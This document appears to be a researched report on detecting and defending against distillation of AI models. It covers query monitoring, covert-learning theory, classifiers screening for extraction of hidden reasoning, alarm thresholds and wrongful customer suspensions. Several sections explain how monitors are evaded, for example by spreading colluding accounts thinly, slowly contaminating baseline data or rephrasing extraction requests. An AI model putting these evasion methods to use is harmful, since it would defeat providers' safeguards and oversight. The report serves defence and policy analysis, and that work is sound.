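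Detection can come late even when it works. The first alarm typically came after one week, when the SmolLM2 student had already gained 8.8 points from the unpadded campaign, over half of its gain from 10,000 queries. The chance of a false alarm also grows with each weekly check, and about a quarter of campaign-free runs on the untouched weeks had one within 16 weeks. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, took about three weeks to catch the same campaign without hollowing. By then the student had gained 12.7 points. Khilar did not measure how long the stricter rule takes with hollowing.

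### Small shares, slow starts and relayed requests

In these tests, the colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the population, whereas fifty accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up 0.05%. To approach realistic shares, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations. As the colluders' share fell from 20% to 0.5%, detection without hollowing fell from 100% to zero.

The true set of colluding accounts still scored above the threshold at every population size when Khilar tested it, but the monitor picked other accounts. Scoring up to 20 groups found 93% to 100% of unpadded campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only with thresholds a provider could not have set in advance. The best threshold a provider could have set gave 5% false alarms. Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or less.

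Alibaba's 25,000 accounts would fall below that level on any service with more than a million active accounts. Dividing the accounts into smaller batches helps only if it groups the colluding accounts together. When Khilar divided them so that each batch contained one colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

A patient attacker can corrupt the comparison with past weeks. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew gradually during the eight weeks the monitor used to learn what normal traffic looks like. On the untouched weeks, detection with hollowing fell from 98% to 32%, and the other versions dropped to 2% or less. A longer history gives little protection, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores and contaminated samples determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of early reference data alongside the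 current data. In the development weeks, this raised detection of the slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%.

Relayed requests may be impossible to detect this way. The hidden campaigns in the experiments ran short of prompts that were both useful and convincing, but a company that forwards its customers' requests keeps receiving new ones. If the forwarded traffic matches that of ordinary users, the α/π bound applies. Khilar did not simulate relays, and real ones may be detectable, for instance if they mix several people's conversations in one account or forward only the valuable requests.

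Another gap is that most of the tests excluded accounts with fewer than 10 queries a week. A user in OpenAI's July case who sent only a handful of matching prompts that week would have been excluded.

The documented campaigns were often less careful than these simulated ones. Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed instruction, and Khilar's monitor caught mathematics campaigns that used a fixed template in 94% of the development weeks.

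### Covert learning and the limits of watching queries

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, efficient query monitoring cannot guarantee protection. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, considered someone who learns an unknown function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, while an observer sees them too. The learning is covert if the observer learns nothing beyond what random examples of the function would have shown. More exactly, an efficient program given only random examples must be able to fake a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from a real one.

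One of their functions is a parity. A secret string of bits marks certain positions in the input, and the function returns 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. A learner who chooses the inputs can find the secret by testing one position at a time, but an observer would see this and learn the secret too. The learner therefore disguises each query by combining it with random examples.

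Suppose the secret is 1010, so the first and third positions count, and the learner wants to know about the first position. The obvious query is 1000. The learner has already received two random examples, 0110 with the answer 1 and 0001 with the answer 0. It combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, to get 0111. It then combines 0111 with 1000 in the same way to get 1111, sends that as its query, and receives 0. Combining this 0 with the two examples' answers gives 1, which is the answer for 1000, so the first position counts.

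The observer sees 1111 but doesn't know which examples went into it. With four bits it could try every combination, but in the real construction the strings are long and the learner adds random errors to the disguise. Identifying the hidden query is then as hard as learning parity with noise (LPN), in which someone must recover a secret parity from random examples whose answers are sometimes wrong. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method can solve LPN. Under a stronger version of that assumption, Canetti and Karchmer extended the result to decision trees of moderate size, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions.

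*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) defines an observational defence as one that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. The defence is complete if innocent clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops those who are copying it. Karchmer proved that, if the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for such decision trees can be sound and also satisfy even a basic form of completeness. The attack in the proof doesn't need to adapt to the particular defence.

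The theorem rules out a general guarantee that query monitoring will protect every model, but it doesn't show that extraction from a language model can always be hidden. The original construction disguises queries as random strings of bits. These go unnoticed only where innocent clients also send random strings, so they would stand out on a text service. Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions, but only for functions that depend on very few parts of the input, and only where each part is independent of the rest, which the words in a sentence are not.

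Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Covert Quantum Learning* that covert learning is meaningful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples, because otherwise the learner can request random examples and has nothing to disguise. Distilling a language model is closer to this easier case, since a student can learn something from the answers to ordinary prompts, though Khilar's experiments suggest that it may learn more slowly. Anand and colleagues add that few new covert learning algorithms have appeared since 2021.

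The theorem also covers only the analysis of queries, so it doesn't limit what a provider can detect from payment records, network addresses and customers' identities.

*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) spreads the learner's queries over *k* servers and limits what the combined records of any *k* − 1 of them could reveal. The method works for functions built from a few simple mathematical components, which again excludes language models. It still illustrates the risk when several cloud platforms offer the same model and keep separate logs, because the guarantee no longer holds once the records of all *k* servers are combined.

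### Combining query tests with account linking

Query monitoring is far more useful once account linking has found part of a campaign. Khilar assumed that a provider had already identified 30% of the colluding accounts, or 15 out of 50, and then added the 50 accounts whose queries were most correlated with theirs in the hollowed matrix. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, including cases where colluders made up 2% or less of the population and no detector worked unaided. The monitor can use the known accounts to find others with the same query pattern, so it no longer has to pick the campaign out from all the innocent groups.

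The test was easier than real work because Khilar set the thresholds knowing the test data, and the procedure was given the size of the campaign. The expanded list would also contain innocent people. Only 35 colluders remained to be found, so if all 50 added accounts were new, at least 15 were innocent. A provider would need to check each addition against other evidence before acting.

Staff can also start linking accounts from their queries. When the monitor flags a dozen accounts for sending unusually similar queries, staff can look for a payment card or phone number that some of them share, then search for it among accounts the monitor missed. Checking account details could also clear innocent groups, since ten accounts running an evaluation may all openly belong to one company.

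Khilar also simulated a more active way to find a campaign's unflagged accounts. The provider slows a flagged group down in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether similar work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, an attacker can't prepare for them, and changes in ordinary traffic won't systematically coincide with them. When unflagged accounts in the campaign took over the delayed work, the test detected this in every run. A campaign that didn't move its work lost 40% of its throughput.

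Innocent teams can share work between accounts too, and a simulated team that did so triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Khilar estimated that each detection would also slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts. The test took twelve weeks, nearly twice as long as the period that Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba covered.

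## Screening requests for attempts to obtain hidden reasoning

A provider can often detect an attempt to obtain a model's hidden reasoning trace from a single request. A classifier can screen the request, check the answer before it leaves the provider's servers, and block the answer if necessary, all without data on the customer's other accounts. This allows the provider to act much sooner than it could by comparing accounts over several weeks, which gives a campaign time to collect useful data.

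Screening is difficult because many honest customers also ask about reasoning. A student may ask for each step in solving an equation, and an accountant may ask why the model rejected an invoice. In both cases the model writes an explanation for the reader, which is part of what the provider sells. The classifier has to allow these requests and block those that try to make the model reproduce or reconstruct its hidden reasoning. Because the provider has the hidden reasoning, it can check whether an answer repeats it.

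By February 2026 Anthropic had classifiers to detect prompts that elicit reasoning for use as training data. In October it published results from a broader set of protections, and OpenAI followed in November.

### What a full trace adds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillation. Anthropic tested how much the traces help by training a student model on the reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. The student trained on full traces solved 43 more problems, a larger gap than chance would usually produce on a test of that size.

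Summaries presumably supplied less than 89% of the benefit, since the student could already solve some of the problems. 许 does not name the student or give its earlier score. Summaries provided about 72% of the gain that full traces did if the student started at 50%, but only 17% if it started at 70%. Either way, a company that never sees a full trace can still train a model that solves more than two-thirds of these problems.

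OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning traces beat those trained on summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). The students were trained on coding and defensive security tasks, and the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that further reinforcement learning can largely remove the benefit of hiding full traces. Its students were small and its tasks were mathematical, which may explain the difference. A serious competitor would probably do this extra training anyway, so a test that stops straight after distillation could overstate the protection.

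### How two-stage screening works

Anthropic's classifier for reasoning extraction has two stages. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the general design, as used in a system that stops Claude from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a second stage, which is more accurate but uses more compute, and which decides whether to block the exchange.

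The first stage of the weapons system is a probe, a small calculation on the internal numbers Claude already produces as it writes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it needs very little extra computation. The second stage combines the probe with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may look different beside the request that produced it.

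Suppose a provider receives a million innocent requests and 1,000 extraction attempts. The first stage of its screening flags 2% of the innocent requests and 98% of the attempts. The second stage checks the flagged requests and confirms 3% of the innocent ones and 95% of the attempts as extraction.

| | Requests received | Flagged by the first stage | Blocked after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent requests | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 600 |
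| Extraction attempts | 1,000 | 980 | 931 |

If the provider blocked everything the first stage flagged, fewer than 5% of its blocks would be correct. Adding the second stage raises that to 61% and cuts the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.06%. The first stage can be oversensitive because its mistakes lead to a second check and don't affect the customer.

Using two stages saves money because the expensive classifier runs on only 2.1% of requests. If that classifier costs a quarter as much as generating an answer, running it on every request would add 25% to the provider's computing bill. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as an answer, the two stages together add 0.1% + 2.1% × 25%, or about 0.6%.

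The 20 attempts that the first stage missed never reach the second stage, so the combined system misses them too. The provider also has to measure the two stages together, because the innocent requests that reach the second stage are the most suspicious-looking ones. The second stage's false-alarm rate on them will usually be higher than on ordinary traffic.

Anthropic reports a similar improvement for the weapons system. The first version, which had no cheap screen, added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The two-stage version added about 1%, and over a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. Reasoning extraction may be harder to screen for, because far more customers have an innocent reason to ask how a model reached its answer than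 to ask about nerve agents.

### Anthropic's October measures

A model working on a long task often needs the reasoning from its earlier steps. The developer's software typically sends the whole conversation back with each new request, so providers give it that reasoning in a protected form that the software can return but not read. Anthropic's first layer of defence limits what customers can do with the protected reasoning.

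许 describes "preserved thinking", a feature Anthropic introduced for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 models. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the history of a conversation with these models. Anthropic also stopped older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that made the original request.

Anthropic runs the second layer, the two-stage classifier, on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and on the two most recent versions of both Opus and Fable. Anthropic says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, close to that of its safeguard against biological weapons. The classifier has blocked several new kinds of attempt, including some requests for earlier reasoning in a different language or format.

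A third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Before then, an operator could try one variation after another without paying for the blocked ones.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. At their peak rate, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could each send only about 70 requests in two hours, but together they could send about 250,000.

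### What the 90–99% fall measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests the new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a more exact description, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

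The figure therefore counts only text from reasoning traces. If a campaign switched from collecting traces to collecting final answers, the defence would look completely successful. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the new total would omit tokens from operators who found a method its classifiers miss.

Anthropic published the figure six weeks after the cut-off date for preserved thinking and less than three weeks after it began charging for blocked requests. Operators had had little time to adapt by then, and the overall fall does not show how much each measure contributed.

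Even a drop this large could leave a large campaign with plenty of data. Suppose an operator had obtained one trace from each of 151 million exchanges, the total that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July. A 90% cut would leave about 15 million traces, and a 99% cut about 1.5 million. For comparison, DeepSeek used around 800,000 examples when it distilled its own R1 model. The actual numbers would be lower because real campaigns get a usable trace from only some of their exchanges. Still, the difference between a 90% and a 99% cut could determine whether a campaign is worth continuing.

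Anthropic adds that distillers can move to less protected models, and urges other developers, platforms and companies that host models to build similar defences. Extraction from Claude could therefore fall while extraction from other models rises.

### What the protections cost

Preserved thinking forces some developers to change working software that edits a conversation's history. A program might do this for ordinary reasons, such as shortening the history to save money or removing a client's name.

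Anthropic also admits that its classifier blocks a very small share of legitimate requests. Even a low error rate can add up for a coding agent, which can make hundreds of requests in one task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that made 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on particular customers, such as a company that sells mathematics tutoring or a team that studies how models reason. Those customers also pay for wrongly blocked requests, so at a rate of 0.1%, a customer that sent a million requests would pay for 1,000 that were wrongly blocked.

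The company has given up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, estimated at trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. The loss may be smaller, because many operators use stolen cards, free credits or heavily discounted plans.

O'Shei objects to hiding the traces at all. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, and a trace often shows the first sign that an autonomous process has stopped following its instructions. Without it, a developer may not notice until the process has done something destructive. Summaries reduce this problem but leave the developer dependent on what the provider chooses to include.

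### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. It came after the July campaign that targeted the company's encrypted traces.

OpenAI handles edited conversations differently from Anthropic. According to O'Shei, its API ties each piece of protected reasoning to the messages that came before it. Developers can still change an earlier message, but the API then drops the reasoning that followed, and the model has to continue without it. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, such as a search engine or a database, because screening only the final answer would miss them.

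日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests had an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

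If a 0.2% success rate held over a million attempts, an operator would obtain 2,000 traces, twice as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train *s1*. OpenAI would have to stop the operator well before that point, so preventing extraction depends on enforcement as well as on the model. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. An average success rate can also hide one attack that works much more often than the others, and operators would use that one.

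OpenAI's percentages can't be ranked against Anthropic's because OpenAI measured how often test attacks succeeded, while Anthropic measured how much text distillers obtained in real use. An undetected campaign would not distort OpenAI's result, but that result covers only attacks its testers thought of. Anthropic's result covers whatever distillers tried, provided that Anthropic detected it. A provider could usefully publish both measures.

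Google has disclosed less about its protections, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that Google did not name those behind the extraction it reported. Gemini used to show users its reasoning, which let the *s1* researchers collect it. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, fear of distillation probably led Google to hide it. Gemini now returns summaries, as GPT and Claude do. None of these accounts gives a success rate or false-alarm rate for Google's defences.

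### What request screening misses

A company can train a student model on ordinary answers without asking for hidden reasoning, because the answers still contain finished code, worked proofs and sound analysis. There is no good reason for a classifier to block a single copy of the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published in February. A provider could make its answers less useful for training by leaving out steps, but Javaheri and colleagues note that a proof with missing steps is as unhelpful to an honest researcher as to a distiller.

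The classifier would also find little to flag in requests for grading or task-writing, and cleaning up traces captured earlier, as Zhipu did, could look like ordinary editing. Most relayed requests would pass, and purchased transcripts would never reach the classifier.

For these cases the provider has to go back to looking for patterns across many requests, and Javaheri and colleagues also suggest that defences working on batches could be more effective. The request classifier can supply some of the evidence if the provider keeps scores that fall short of a block in each account's records and looks for groups of accounts with an unusual number of near misses. The provider has to allow for volume, since a classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten of every 10,000 innocent requests. Ten flags from a customer that sends 10,000 requests mean very little, but ten flags across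 five new accounts that have sent 40 requests between them would justify a closer look.

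## Setting the alarm where many customers are legitimately heavy users

Suspicious accounts often turn out to belong to honest customers. Testers, software teams and companies with millions of documents to process send large, repetitive or coordinated workloads, and many pay the provider well. Before setting an alarm, a provider has to decide how many such customers it is willing to disturb for each colluding account it catches.

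### Customers who look like distillers

People who evaluate models send fixed sets of questions, often from several accounts, and Khilar's query monitor flagged them about as often as it flagged distillers. But evaluators usually want to compare models, while distillers want answers from the best model they can reach. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, found a likely evaluation in traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs many models. Sixteen accounts, each using a different model, each sent exactly 273 requests in one hour and were active at the same moments. A provider that offers only its own models would see just a fraction of such a comparison.

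Safety testers are harder to tell apart from extractors. They may send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request or press a model to reveal its hidden reasoning, just as an extractor would. An advance agreement with the provider may be the only clear difference.

A company that sorts a million customer emails into categories sends the same template day and night, but the lengths of its requests and answers can help distinguish it from a distiller. An email of 1,000 tokens might produce a label of 5 tokens, while a distiller's question of 100 tokens might produce an answer of 2,000. A short label teaches a student model little about solving problems. However, a rule that cleared every customer with short answers could also clear some distillers, because some had Claude grade work against a rubric, which involves long inputs and potentially short answers.

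Permitted generation of training data can look identical to illicit distillation. Suppose a provider allows a bank to use its model's answers to train a small model that recognises phishing emails. A competitor could send the same prompts, and the only differences would be the bank's agreement with the provider and what each company did with the answers. Customers may also lose track of what a provider allows. In the forum thread *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access*, a user who was learning to use OpenAI's API complained that the company had flagged the account for distillation. Someone replied that OpenAI's documentation had described distillation as a normal process about a year earlier.

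Software teams may run dozens of coding agents at once, at all hours and with the same long instructions. On a real product, the agents usually return to the same files for weeks, and each change builds on earlier ones. A distiller is more likely to start many unrelated tasks, because variety improves the training data. The provider would have to compare customers' private code over time to use this difference, and a consultancy with many clients would still look like a distiller. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a developer blamed a suspension by Google on running several parallel sessions in the company's own coding tool. A reply announced that Google would automatically restore all affected accounts.

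Classrooms can produce several warning signs at once. Two hundred students might open accounts in the same week, connect through one university network and ask about the same ten problems on the night before a deadline. However, students tend to ask follow-up questions, and most stop when the deadline passes, whereas a distiller would move on to new problems.

Resellers and large companies may spread ordinary work over many accounts. Khilar's timing study shows how closely this can resemble a campaign. It ignores the content of requests and looks only at when they start and finish. If a few workers share a large set of accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending the next request, the accounts take turns being busy. The study measures this with the ratio

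*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests account *i* has in progress at a given moment, *N* is the group's total, and Var is the variance over time. For independent accounts, *R* is about 1. If *K* workers are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and pick randomly among *M* accounts, *R* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/*M*). Eight workers who are busy 80% of the time and share 40 accounts give an *R* of about 0.2, because the total barely changes while individual accounts start and stop.

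In one live test, *R* was about 0.08 for a simulated campaign that picked accounts at random and about 0.09 for a simulated honest company that shared one queue of work among ten accounts. The test correctly found shared software in both cases, but it could not show what the software was for. In the Chutes traffic, Khilar also found real groups of 46 and 56 accounts whose members each sent almost the same number of requests. Nobody outside Chutes can tell whether those groups were resellers, companies or distillers. A legitimate reseller could show the provider that it has real customers who return over time, but one of those customers might still be a distiller.

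### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 collude, and its detector catches 90% of the colluding accounts. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

precision = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*]

where π is the share of accounts that collude (0.0005 here), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Colluding accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
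|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.3% | 450 | about 3,000 | 13% |
| 5% | 450 | about 50,000 | under 1% |

For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the detector could flag only 50 innocent accounts. That would require a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, or one innocent account in 20,000.

These numbers are illustrative. A provider can't simply insert a published false-alarm rate into the formula, because none of the following rates is the share of innocent accounts flagged. Liu and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% for batches of 1,500 queries. The target for Khilar's monitor was false alarms in 1% of weekly tests of a whole population. Anthropic's rate, below 0.1%, is for a classifier that screens requests.

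Heavy users trigger the most false alarms because they send the most requests. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request, a provider that suspended every account after a single flagged request would soon lose many of its busiest customers. If the provider instead tested queries in batches of 1,500, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per batch, a legitimate customer who sends 1.5 million queries a month would still trigger about three false alarms a month.

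Repeated testing has a similar effect. If a provider tests every account weekly with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of innocent accounts at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably affect fewer customers but flag them repeatedly, because their unusual work continues from week to week. The provider can reduce this burden by recording why a reviewer cleared an account and reopening the case only if the account's traffic changes.

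### Choosing a threshold

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more colluding accounts. The table shows three settings for an invented detector, applied to the same million accounts. It assumes the provider has ten reviewers who can each check 16 accounts a day.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Colluding accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Working days to review |
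|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 300 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Loose | 98% | 1% | 490 | 10,000 | 66 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 150 more colluding accounts and flags 900 more innocent ones, or six for each additional colluding account caught. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches only 40 more colluding accounts and flags 225 more innocent ones for each. The middle setting is therefore better than the strict one if missing a colluding account does more than six times as much harm as flagging an innocent one, and the loose setting is better than the middle one only if it does more than 225 times as much.

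Suppose missing a colluding account costs the provider $2,000 and wrongly suspending a customer costs $500. If every alarm leads to automatic suspension, missing an account costs four times as much as a false alarm, and the strict setting is best. If reviewers instead check each account before suspension and clear every innocent customer at $25 each, missing an account costs 80 times as much as a false alarm, and the middle setting is best. If a missed account costs $20,000, the ratio is 800 and the loose setting is best. But ten reviewers would need about three months to check the loose setting's alarms, and finishing in two days would take more than 300 reviewers. A campaign can collect a useful training set in hours.

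The calculation can overstate the benefit of a loose threshold because it treats each colluding account separately. If a strict alarm finds 30 accounts in a campaign, the provider may find the rest through payment records or shared prompts. A strict threshold would be riskier against several small, unrelated campaigns, since it could miss some completely.

A provider may also need a separate threshold for heavy users. One score in Khilar's timing study is meant to detect accounts that software uses in a fixed rotation, and any value above 6 triggers an alarm. In one hour of Chutes traffic, 1% of randomly assembled groups of heavy accounts scored above 6.7. For groups of light accounts in the same hour, the 1% cutoff was at most 3.4. Khilar concludes that each service should set the threshold from its own past traffic.

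### Adding a second signal

A second signal can remove most false alarms if it is largely unrelated to the first. Take the detector that flags 450 colluding accounts and 1,000 innocent ones. Suppose the provider also checks for payment details that match a banned account, and finds them on 80% of colluding accounts and 2% of innocent ones. If the signals are independent, 360 colluding accounts and 20 innocent ones show both signals. Requiring both raises precision from 31% to 95%, but lowers the share of colluding accounts caught from 90% to 72%.

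The benefit is much smaller if the same innocent customers tend to trigger both signals. The original detector might mostly flag customers of legitimate resellers, who send similar prompts and whose accounts all share the reseller's payment details. If 40% of the flagged innocent accounts also match a banned account's payment details, 400 of them remain flagged after the check. Precision would then be 47%, even though the payment check flags only 2% of innocent accounts overall.

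One work habit can set off several alarms. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a developer described using OpenAI's coding tool on a personal computer while connected remotely to an office workstation. Activity came from two devices and more than one network at once, which the developer suspected had triggered an enforcement action.

Timing and content alarms may not be independent, even though a timing test never reads the prompts, because a labelling company that sends one template from several accounts could trigger both. Khilar also shows that timing is weak evidence when it is the first test applied. If honest groups that share software across accounts outnumber campaigns by ten to one, only 9% of timing alarms will be correct. Khilar examined three hours of Chutes traffic and found one rotating group in each, among roughly 1,600 to 3,100 active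 accounts. At a similar rate, a service with a million active accounts would have several hundred such groups. Khilar expects fewer where the provider ties accounts to verified identities.

Khilar therefore recommends waiting for a reliable alarm about extraction, then using timing to find other accounts in the same group. In one test, the provider knew 20% of a simulated campaign's accounts and selected as many likely members as the campaign had. About 72% of its choices were correct when the campaign's software picked accounts at random, but only 29% when it picked the least busy account. For the honest company, every choice was correct, so if the original alarm is wrong, timing can spread the mistake to all of a company's accounts.

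A provider can test whether two signals are independent by running them on customers it knows to be honest. If one signal flags 1% of these customers, the other flags 2%, and the two are independent, only about 0.02% should be flagged by both. If 0.5% are flagged by both, the signals are largely flagging the same customers. A useful second signal would use a different kind of evidence, such as whether the customer has a real product that needs the answers.

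### Ways to spare heavy users

**Declared use.** A customer could tell the provider in advance that it plans to sort two million emails in March, and the provider could then raise an alarm only if the traffic didn't match that plan. But a distiller could describe an equally plausible project, so the provider would need to check that a real business was behind it. Small developers may have nothing to show before launch, and many companies don't know months ahead how they will use a model.

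The provider could set a higher alarm threshold for customers after verifying their identity. But this would make their accounts worth more to thieves and resellers, and verification can exclude honest people. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users who say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. These bans may have had nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban, although a passport shows citizenship rather than where a person lives.

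A researcher access programme could let academics and safety testers do work that would normally set off an alarm. Distillers can apply too, as Anthropic found with its education and security-research programmes. The company would also decide who may test its products, which could shut out its critics. An independent body could approve researchers instead, though it would need enough expertise to check their projects.

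A provider could raise limits as customers build up account history, for example by starting them at 100 requests a day and doubling the limit each week. After ten weeks, a customer could send about 100,000 requests a day. That would be too slow for a business moving a finished product from a competitor. It would also hardly stop a campaign with 5,000 accounts, which could send 500,000 requests on its first day. The campaign's operators could also buy older accounts or leave new ones unused until their limits rise.

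A human reviewer can look up a flagged retailer's website and see why it needs 100,000 product descriptions. But review takes time and may require staff to read confidential prompts. For customers with zero data retention, there is no text to read. If only 13% of alarms are correct, reviewers may get used to dismissing them and overlook a real campaign. The provider could check for this by mixing known extraction cases into the review queue.

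### Suspended customers and their appeals

Several customers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum about suspensions for distillation. In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, Yobelock described building a tool that rewrites marketing copy, using OpenAI's own evaluation platform and more than 100 automated tests. After about six weeks, Yobelock had received only automatic replies to many requests. OpenAI staff then apologised for the poor communication and moved the discussion to a private support ticket. The thread does not include the outcome.

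dima7711, in *Account Deactivation*, reported a distillation ban on the developer account behind an iPhone chat app. OpenAI also blocked the developer's personal ChatGPT subscription. An attempt to appeal by email produced an automatic reply that OpenAI couldn't find the account, a problem that Yobelock reported too. dima7711 argued that request signing and strict limits made distillation through the app impossible in principle. These measures do make it harder, but a determined user could still automate the app itself. The developer asked OpenAI for approximate times or examples so that he could look for abusive users. Such details would help an honest developer, but they could also help a distiller learn what to change.

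In *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"*, Tommy (2026) appealed against a ban in July 2026, saying he had used the account only for academic research, learning and everyday work. The public thread closed without an answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify what these customers say they did, and distillers also have every reason to complain, so the complaints are better evidence of a poor appeals process than of a high error rate.

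A case that reports do not connect to distillation shows the effect of a mistaken suspension more clearly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the company Belo in April. For about 15 hours, employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other tools. The only explanation was a vague message about a breach of the usage policy, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic later restored access, reportedly because the alarm was false. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident.

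Some wrongful suspensions have causes other than detection errors. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records that OpenAI incorrectly suspended some accounts on 5 June and restored them the same day, apparently after a billing fault. Complaints about suspensions are therefore not enough to measure how well distillation detection works.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. The company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans) and overturned 42,000 bans (about 11% of those appealed, or 0.4% of all bans). The January edition gives a figure of 1.45 million banned accounts for the previous six months.

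The 0.4% is a share of banned accounts, not of innocent ones, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It probably leaves out many mistaken bans, since some innocent users never appeal and reviewers can reject valid appeals. It may also include correct bans that Anthropic overturned to give rule-breakers another chance.

The figures also combine bans for every reason. Anthropic reports tens of thousands of distillation bans, which would be less than 1% of the total, so the overall overturn rate could look low even if a large share of the distillation bans were wrong. No provider has published the share of innocent accounts that its distillation detection flags, the share of colluding accounts it misses, or the share of distillation bans later overturned.

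### What the terms of service forbid

Whether an alarm is false depends partly on the provider's terms of service. Toner says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the campaigns reported early in 2026 a breach of their terms, because the goal was to train competing models. A university group might distil the same model for a study and never release a product. If the provider's terms forbid this, it could count the alarm as correct, though most researchers would call it a mistake.

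Maldonado points out in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that providers' terms differ, change often and frequently prohibit conduct that poses little or no security risk. A detector built to enforce such terms could have a low measured error rate and still block a lot of harmless research. Maldonado would instead focus on customers who combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and would protect academic research and legitimate security testing. That would exclude most of the honest heavy users described here, but also a competitor that openly distils a model through a single account in its own name.

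Terms of service can also discourage people from evaluating models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that independent safety researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, and asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. The image-generation company Midjourney had recently banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he reported that its model could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Southen was testing whether the model had memorised copyrighted images, which requires the same kind of repeated querying as extracting them.

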